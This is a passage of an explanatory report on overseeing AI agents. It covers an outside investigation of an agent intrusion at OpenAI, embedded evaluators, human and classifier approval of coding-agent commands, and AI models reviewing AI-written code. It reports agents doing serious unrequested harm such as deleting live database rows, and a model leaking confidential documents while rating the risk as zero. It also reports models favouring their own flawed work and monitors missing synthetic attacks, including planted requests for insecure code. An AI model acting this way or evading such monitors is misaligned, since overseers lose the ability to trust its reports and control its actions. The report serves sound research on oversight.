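The visits show how much an outsider's view depends on the company. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of what individual agents had done, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited the investigators back and eventually gave them 1,196 records from a broader search. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the records for the agent that had written each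 one. They estimated from this that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The investigators also lacked context that an insider might have supplied quickly. They thought for some time "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved.

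METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models because the records were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the analysis, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators were organisationally separate from OpenAI, but they relied for much of their reading on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident.

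OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though METR could describe the terms and say whether important material was missing. This was an improvement on June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In the August report, METR also admitted that its staff worried harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. This subtler pressure comes from repeated contact with companies, so refusing payment doesn't remove it.

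In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that the company had dictated the terms and limited the data to one week. METR's account supports the criticism that OpenAI set the limits. But according to METR, OpenAI also twice gave the investigators more access than it had first agreed to.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators depend on employees willing to explain things, so how the company treats those employees matters. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

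On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with them.

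Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller version of their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that internal policies for the investigation were "being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. The letter connects only Korbak's dismissal with METR. It says Balesni's outside contacts were part of work on an agreement between AI companies, which he had discussed with board members and senior executives. In Wang's case, it says she accidentally opened an email to an executive and reported it within minutes.

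OpenAI has not published what it thinks Korbak shared, so outsiders can't tell whether he broke a rule. Whichever account is right, a company should write down, before a review starts, what employees may tell an outside reviewer. If the rules are unclear, careful employees will say less than the company would have allowed, and the reviewer won't know what is missing.

### Evaluators inside the company

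In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic began with METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, but METR can say publicly whether it finds them justified.

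OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Critics also complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

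Some of the terms are stricter about publication than about access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities within the one large training run it will examine.

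METR has disagreed with Anthropic despite having close access to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. One published disagreement can't show how often METR would miss a problem, but a captured evaluator would have been less likely to publish it.

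Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. METR's evaluators have similar daily access, but they work at Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, whereas a bank can't legally remove its examiners and a nuclear plant can't legally exclude its resident inspectors. METR's evaluators therefore have to consider whether a company will invite them back.

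How financially independent a reviewer should be is also unsettled. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks companies to use evaluators that have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. On the day the forum published it, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture knows a lot about how companies use AI, but it already had a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models, so the arrangement appears not to meet the letter's condition about other business.

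Even a well-placed evaluator can be ignored, as the FAA's red team was. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions about developing models. The published terms cover what evaluators can see and publish in far more detail than what a company must do when an evaluator finds a fault.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moves towards making outside evaluation a standing duty. Companies sign it voluntarily, and following it is one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and the company must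 not control their conclusions.

The code lets a company skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception exists because few people who know enough about these models work outside the companies that make them. The duty covers tests of models and gives evaluators no general right to investigate an incident, so a team in METR's position last July would still have needed an invitation.

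## When a person approves the agent's actions and code

An outside evaluator such as METR examines an agent's work for a few days or weeks. The rest of the time, the person who approves what an agent does is usually the person who gave it the task. A coding agent shows its permission prompts to whoever is using it. GitHub says that when its Copilot agent finishes a change, it requests a review from the user who asked for the change. People tend to give agents work in their own area, so this user is often also the domain owner.

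The refund engineer knows what they asked for and which files the agent has no reason to touch. But they also want the failed refunds gone, and every refusal delays that. Since June, when a project merges a change that Copilot wrote, GitHub's generated release notes credit both the agent and the person who asked for the change (*Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). This credit adds a little to the requester's stake in the result, though few people would approve a bad change to get it.

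### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) described an experiment on how well people answer permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

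The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind *auto mode*, the setting in which a model approves most steps in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published the overlap between the two sets of refusals, and the other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
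|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' miss rate was 86.4% and the classifier's was 11.0%. Both missed 110 of the commands, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been 9.5%, which gives a ρ of about 0.09. Even this small correlation made the testers less useful as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. Adding one of these testers after the classifier would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

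Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw in total. If there were only a handful, the 89% depends on how the classifier handles those few. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at a random point in the session. If it didn't, part of the drop could come from testers who click quickly and so reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

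The testers were not working in their own code, so they had no files of their own to lose and no history with the project. They hardly needed to know the project, because the commands were meant to look dangerous to any programmer who read them. The experiment therefore measures attention and doesn't compare domain owners with outsiders, which limits its use for choosing a reviewer. An owner might do better because they have something to lose, or worse because they have approved the same harmless commands every day for a year.

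Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. Its post promotes auto mode partly on the grounds that business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though even considerable bias would not erase a gap between 13.6% and 89%.

### Refusing commands and refusing plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, which is probably part of the explanation. But most commands are harmless and deserve approval, while someone may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. Neither figure measures how often people miss a faulty command or plan, because nobody knows how many were faulty.

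Reviewing a plan makes better use of an owner's knowledge than reviewing individual commands. The refund agent's commands looked harmless one at a time, but a plan would have shown that declined refunds would go to another card. An owner who knew about the shops in the EU could have objected before the agent wrote any code. The plan would also have included the thirty-second limit, but the owner would have approved it because it was the owner's idea.

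According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Without a classifier, these users would often have no check on the agent's actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode. If people keep the prompts on for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if the prompts help, just as new auditors can look bad because the companies they audit are disorganized.

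Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen something else. Approving each step used to be the default on those plans and is now optional. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Given the experiment, this advice will work only if those reviews are rare enough for people to read what they are approving.

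### Context helped the classifier too

Context can help an automated monitor as well as a person. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and sent Anthropic a set that had succeeded, with advice on how to stop them. Anthropic strengthened the monitoring classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether the agent was about to send code to a public or private destination, since an upload that is routine when the destination is private can be a leak when it is public.

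Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Other things changed besides the context, so context may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

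Even with more context, the classifier would probably not stop the refund change, because editing refund code is an ordinary action and the engineer had asked for the thirty-second rule. Whoever reviews the finished code would have to catch the faults.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%, usually together with an AI tool. The study counts a change as unreviewed if a maintainer reads and merges it without commenting, so people must have read more of the code than these figures suggest.

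In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones.

These instructions can turn a reviewer into a contributor. Suppose the engineer from the other team tells the agent to wait sixty seconds instead of thirty and then approves the result. That engineer is now partly judging their own idea, and the new code will still pay some customers twice. Duma and colleagues point out that such comments make it harder to separate evaluating a change from working on it. Counting human comments is therefore a poor way for a company to check that its agents get independent review.

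The study did not examine whether reviewers caught faults. It also did not separate reviewers who gave the agent its task from those who didn't, so it can't show how often people review work they requested themselves.

### What reviewers say they need before approving

Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code than with code written by people. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

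| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually approves because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if one part can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
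| Stops to ask for more information if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

When checking difficult logic, 65% of respondents ran or inspected the tests for an AI-written change, compared with 52% for a human-written one. But fewer accepted tests as enough reason to approve an AI-written change than a human-written one. This is sensible if the agent also wrote the tests, since they may share the code's mistaken assumptions, as the refund agent's tests did.

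When a colleague has written the code, a reviewer can ask why they did it that way. When an agent has written it, the nearest equivalent to that colleague is the person who wrote the request. Rahman and colleagues describe this person as a partial substitute for an author, someone who can take responsibility for the change but can't necessarily explain it. More than half of respondents said that the requester's expertise affected their trust, but 50% would ask the requester to clarify difficult logic, compared with 71% who would ask a human author.

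About a third wanted someone to state that they could explain and maintain the AI-written change, twice as many as for a human-written one. Few wanted just the name of a future maintainer in either case. So the refund engineer can help with the review without approving anything, by explaining to someone else why thirty seconds seemed long enough, and might discover the fault while doing so.

Among people who found AI-written changes harder to approve, the most common complaint, made by 40%, was that the code ignored the project's context or the rules of its domain. This supports choosing a reviewer who has that knowledge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more answers from the same 239 people. When asked what rule they would change in their team, 26 of the 171 who gave usable answers suggested sending risky changes to particular people. One wanted a domain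 owner to review any AI-written change that touched permissions or passwords.

These findings rely on what reviewers say they do, and the people who answered a survey about AI code sent by email or LinkedIn may care more about the subject than most. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer who intends to be strict may still approve an incorrect change when it is long and hard to follow.

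### Whether the requester's approval counts

Requiring the domain owner to review risky changes is a problem when the owner is the person who asked for them. GitHub doesn't count an approval from the user who asked Copilot for the change, though its help pages are inconsistent about whether that user can submit one. GitHub says this restriction preserves the controls people expect from a rule on required approvals. Without the restriction, an engineer could both request and approve a change in a process meant to involve two people.

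The restriction has several gaps:

- It only matters if the project requires approvals. Otherwise, a person must still review and merge Copilot's work, but that person can be the one who requested it.
- Repository owners and administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. If the refund engineer administers the project, the restriction depends on their self-restraint.
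- As GitHub words it, the restriction applies to the person who asked for the pull request. It doesn't mention a second engineer who gives the agent further instructions and then approves what it produces.
- The second approval may not come from a person, since administrators can let Copilot's own code review count.

GitHub documents this treatment of requesters for Copilot. A company that uses another developer's agent should check who can approve changes the agent submits under its own account, because GitHub's general ban on approving one's own pull request may then apply to that account and not to the engineer who instructed the agent.

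Excluding the requester is reasonable, but it can leave the decision to someone who knows nothing about refunds. The company needs at least one other person who knows the code, such as the engineer who moved to another department or a colleague who has already reviewed several refund changes. Without such a person, the owner's comments matter more, even though their approval doesn't count.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

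In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell and Ghosh, of Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, think that approving an agent's work gradually makes people worse at it. The user has to judge whether each step is safe while also trying to get something done. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts approving them without paying much attention. They call this *approval fatigue*.

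In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. In the refund case, an engineer who lets the agent write all the refund code for two years may forget how the banks behave and may miss what has changed. The company would still list that engineer as the domain owner, even though they would be losing the familiarity that made them a good reviewer.

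The last step is a feedback loop, because developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make faults harder to spot. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as an approval counts as a success whether or not anybody checked the work.

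This position paper presents no new experiment. It draws on research on older kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users, developers' accounts of their experience, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this directly measures how well someone oversees an agent after a year of doing so, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop a potential one. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which fits the first step of the loop, but a single session can't show that anyone's skills had declined.

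Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply, more convincingly, that a tired person won't read a better explanation either, and that a fluent but wrong one can make approval more likely.

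Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, want to save people's attention for fewer and larger decisions. They suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all of it together, much as a pull request does. The two disagree more about what people should do between reviews. Anthropic presents long uninterrupted runs as a benefit, while Mitchell and colleagues want people to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI so that they stay able to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that users may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

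They recommend an overseer who has the expertise to evaluate the agent's output and does not benefit from its approval, and the refund company needs a reviewer who meets both conditions. They also want companies to drop productivity targets that penalize careful checking. An engineer with no stake in the refund change may still approve it too quickly if their manager counts how many reviews they finish in a week.

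### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

European Union law imposes some human oversight duties for *high-risk* AI systems, which include ones that analyse job applicants' CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). An agent that only edits refund code would probably fall outside this group, but a lender's agent that decides who gets credit could well fall within it.

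Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Among other things, the people overseeing the system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

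The second duty falls on *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A loan officer who can see that a decision is wrong but isn't allowed to reverse it would lack the authority. Support is the vaguest requirement. It could reasonably include enough time to read each case, since Anthropic's testers were professionals with full power to refuse a command and still approved most of the dangerous ones.

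Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 26 requires an overseer to have competence, training, authority and support, but not independence. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans granted could meet these requirements. A lender that wants an overseer with no stake in the decision will have to add that requirement itself.

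## When another AI model does the review

If nobody suitable is free to review the refund change, the payments company can give the job to a model. It has four options, which differ in how close the reviewer is to the agent:

- the same model, in the conversation in which it wrote the code
- the same model in a new session
- a relative, meaning another model from the same *model family* (models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or a common ancestor)
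- a model from another developer

A reviewer model that is less similar to the agent should make fewer of the same mistakes. It may also be a better or worse reviewer in general, and much of the evidence doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of general reviewing ability.

### AI reviewers on GitHub

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examines public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for pull requests that AI products both wrote and reviewed. Of the 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents that the study identified, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review.

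The use of AI models to review AI agents' work grew rapidly in 2025. In the first quarter, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 40 cases where the agent and reviewer were the same product and 57 where they were different products. By the third quarter, those counts had risen to 57,080 and 25,492.

The choice of reviewer depends heavily on the coding tool. Of the Copilot pull requests that an AI reviewed, 96% had a review from Copilot itself. The figure was 54% for OpenAI's Codex and under 1% for Claude Code. Many projects probably use whatever reviewer comes with their tool, without comparing it with others.

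These figures don't measure how often a model reviews its own work, because two products can run the same model and one product can run several developers' models. GitHub's Rubber Duck reviewer, for example, pairs Claude with GPT. The counts are also minimums, since they leave out private code and any agent that left no recognisable signature. A person may have reviewed some of the same changes.

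Of the four products with enough reviews of both their own and other code, three left about 60% more comments per pull request on their own. Leniency toward their own code might be expected to produce fewer comments. However, a few pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not match the two groups of pull requests by size or programming language. They also had no record of which comments were correct.

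### Checking its own work in the same conversation

The cheapest check is to ask the agent, as soon as it finishes, whether what it did was correct and safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well this works with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They presented the same action in three ways:

- In the baseline, the user pastes the action into a new conversation and asks for a rating.
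- In the *previous-turn* format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the *same-turn* format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

The action is the same each time, so the quality of the work can't explain a difference in the ratings. Khullar and colleagues also varied whether the model had really produced the action or only appeared to.

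In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The researchers measured how well the models' ratings separated working patches from failing ones, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

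The AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the model ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order in a new conversation, and 8 to 11 in 100 when it was rating what it had just written. The decline came mainly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

The same thing happened with safety. In another test, Khullar and colleagues planted requests for insecure code in comments that looked like maintainers' notes, then kept the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents and rated the risk at 0 out of 10, but rated the same action at 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Shifts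 in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, the researchers told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the action was in the conversation as the model's own reply, and letting the model reason for longer did not consistently reduce it. A company that wants to avoid the bias should therefore have the model review the work in a new conversation, and needn't worry much about hiding the author's name.

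The bias is easy to miss in testing because developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, because the bias is usually much weaker when the model didn't write the code. A developer who relied on that test would expect 0.99 but get about 0.9 once the monitor started rating its own work. The developer might also choose the wrong cut-off for approval, since the model rates its own bad patches higher than the bad patches in the test. A fair test has the model produce the actions and then rate them in the format the company plans to use.

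Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, so the size of the effect in an agent session lasting several hours is unknown. The effect also didn't appear for every model in every setting.

Self-checks can still be useful, especially when the agent can run its code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal and found that they checked over 99% of the solutions they completed. When a check indicated an error, there was one about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly found. If an agent reports a problem with its own work, the company should take the report seriously, but a clean result, like the refund agent's passing tests, is weak evidence.

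### The same model in a new session

A new session removes the bias that comes from the conversation, but not everything that makes a model favour its own work. A model that compares several texts tends to choose its own, which is called *self-preference*. Khullar and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues, who linked this preference to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own writing, and Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, which includes their own. The preference can survive in a new session because the wording is still there. It isn't always a fault, because a strong model's answer may be the best one.

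In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found less benefit from a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of work it had written in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is high only if a reviewer finds most of the planted errors and raises few false alarms. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for a second review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

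The way Song planted the errors may explain why this result differs from Khullar and colleagues'. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted the errors in separate sessions after writing the originals, so in the original conversation it was looking for mistakes it had not made there. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is strongest when a model rates what it has just produced. The new session also left out the original request, so Song's comparison changed two things at once.

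Neither study gives a company a reason to keep the review in the old conversation, unless the small saving in computing cost matters a lot. But a new session of the model has the same training, so it won't help with mistakes that come from that training.

### A relative from the same family

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

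A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's will approve a wrong answer if both have made the same mistake. If they have made different mistakes, the answers won't match, which gives somebody a reason to check.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared architecture added about 8 points where the researchers had that information. When two closely related Llama models from Meta both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched in more than 99% of such cases, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The developer's name is therefore an imperfect guide to how independent two models are.

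Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges in place of an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It often overrated models from its own company even more. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this favouritism extends beyond models from the same family. They had nine AI judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even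 after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and whether the models were related.

These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability. Still, the correlations suggest that a related model is a poor reviewer because it shares the agent's mistakes, and that an unrelated model that shares as many would be just as poor.

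### Two trials of another developer's model

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a company choosing a code reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote programs for 116 contest problems of medium or high difficulty, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer had the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and it had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests then checked whether the returned program worked.

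| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex's drafts yielded 21 more working programs after Claude reviewed them and 15 more after Codex did. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a different model, and Claude's greater ability could account for the rest. Codex's review harmed Claude's drafts, fixing no more of them than Claude's own review did and breaking 13 that had worked.

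Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from the difference in ability between the two models. They cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, in which repairs helped most when the model making them was stronger than the one that wrote the draft. Xiang and colleagues' results fit that pattern, but they don't show that Claude reviews better because it comes from a different developer. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, slightly fewer programs worked than when Claude wrote them alone.

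Because the reviewer had to return a program, it could also break code that worked. In one case, Codex replaced a working solution with a different method that failed. If Codex had only been able to approve or object, the 13 broken programs might have been false alarms, which take up someone's time but don't put a fault into the code. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and contest problems are much smaller and more self-contained than a company's refund system.

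Song's experiment is more favourable to mixing models. The reviewers were Claude, GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models. In the main comparison, one Claude review in a new session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews in separate new sessions found 64, or 42.7%. Song also tried other combinations of the recorded reviews. The mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

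However, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors in the work for which both sessions succeeded, and the mixed pair found 82. That difference wasn't statistically significant. The mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair because its two reviewers were different, because GPT-5.4 was better at finding these errors, or for both reasons.

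Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65 in common, which gives an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.31, so their misses were well short of independent even though the models come from different developers.

Song audited the data before the analysis and reports several problems with it:

- In one run of Claude's reviews of its own work, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. They may not have been genuine model output, so Song excluded the run. The remaining same-model reviews have no raw output to check them against.
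- Fourteen calls to the other developers' models failed, and the experiment had originally counted them as reviews that found nothing. Song excluded these too.
- A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A finding could get credit merely for pointing to the right line.
- The work and the descriptions of its errors were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English. The matching program looked for shared keywords, so it may have overlooked correct findings by Claude.
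- GPT-5.4 could read files in the folder where it was working, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but it might have had access to them.

The language problem casts the most doubt on the main result, because it could have made the two Claude reviews look worse than they were. Song's figures are a reason to test mixed pairs, but not a basis for predicting how much a company would gain.

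The experiment also illustrates the kind of information an outside model may lack. Song used keywords to sort the false alarms raised by the GPT and Gemini reviewers, and attributed 187 of 1,995 to missing information. Most of these were incorrect claims that a tool or feature did not exist. Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on code, at 40.7% against 37.2%, but GPT-5.4 scored much higher on the tutorials. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

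### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

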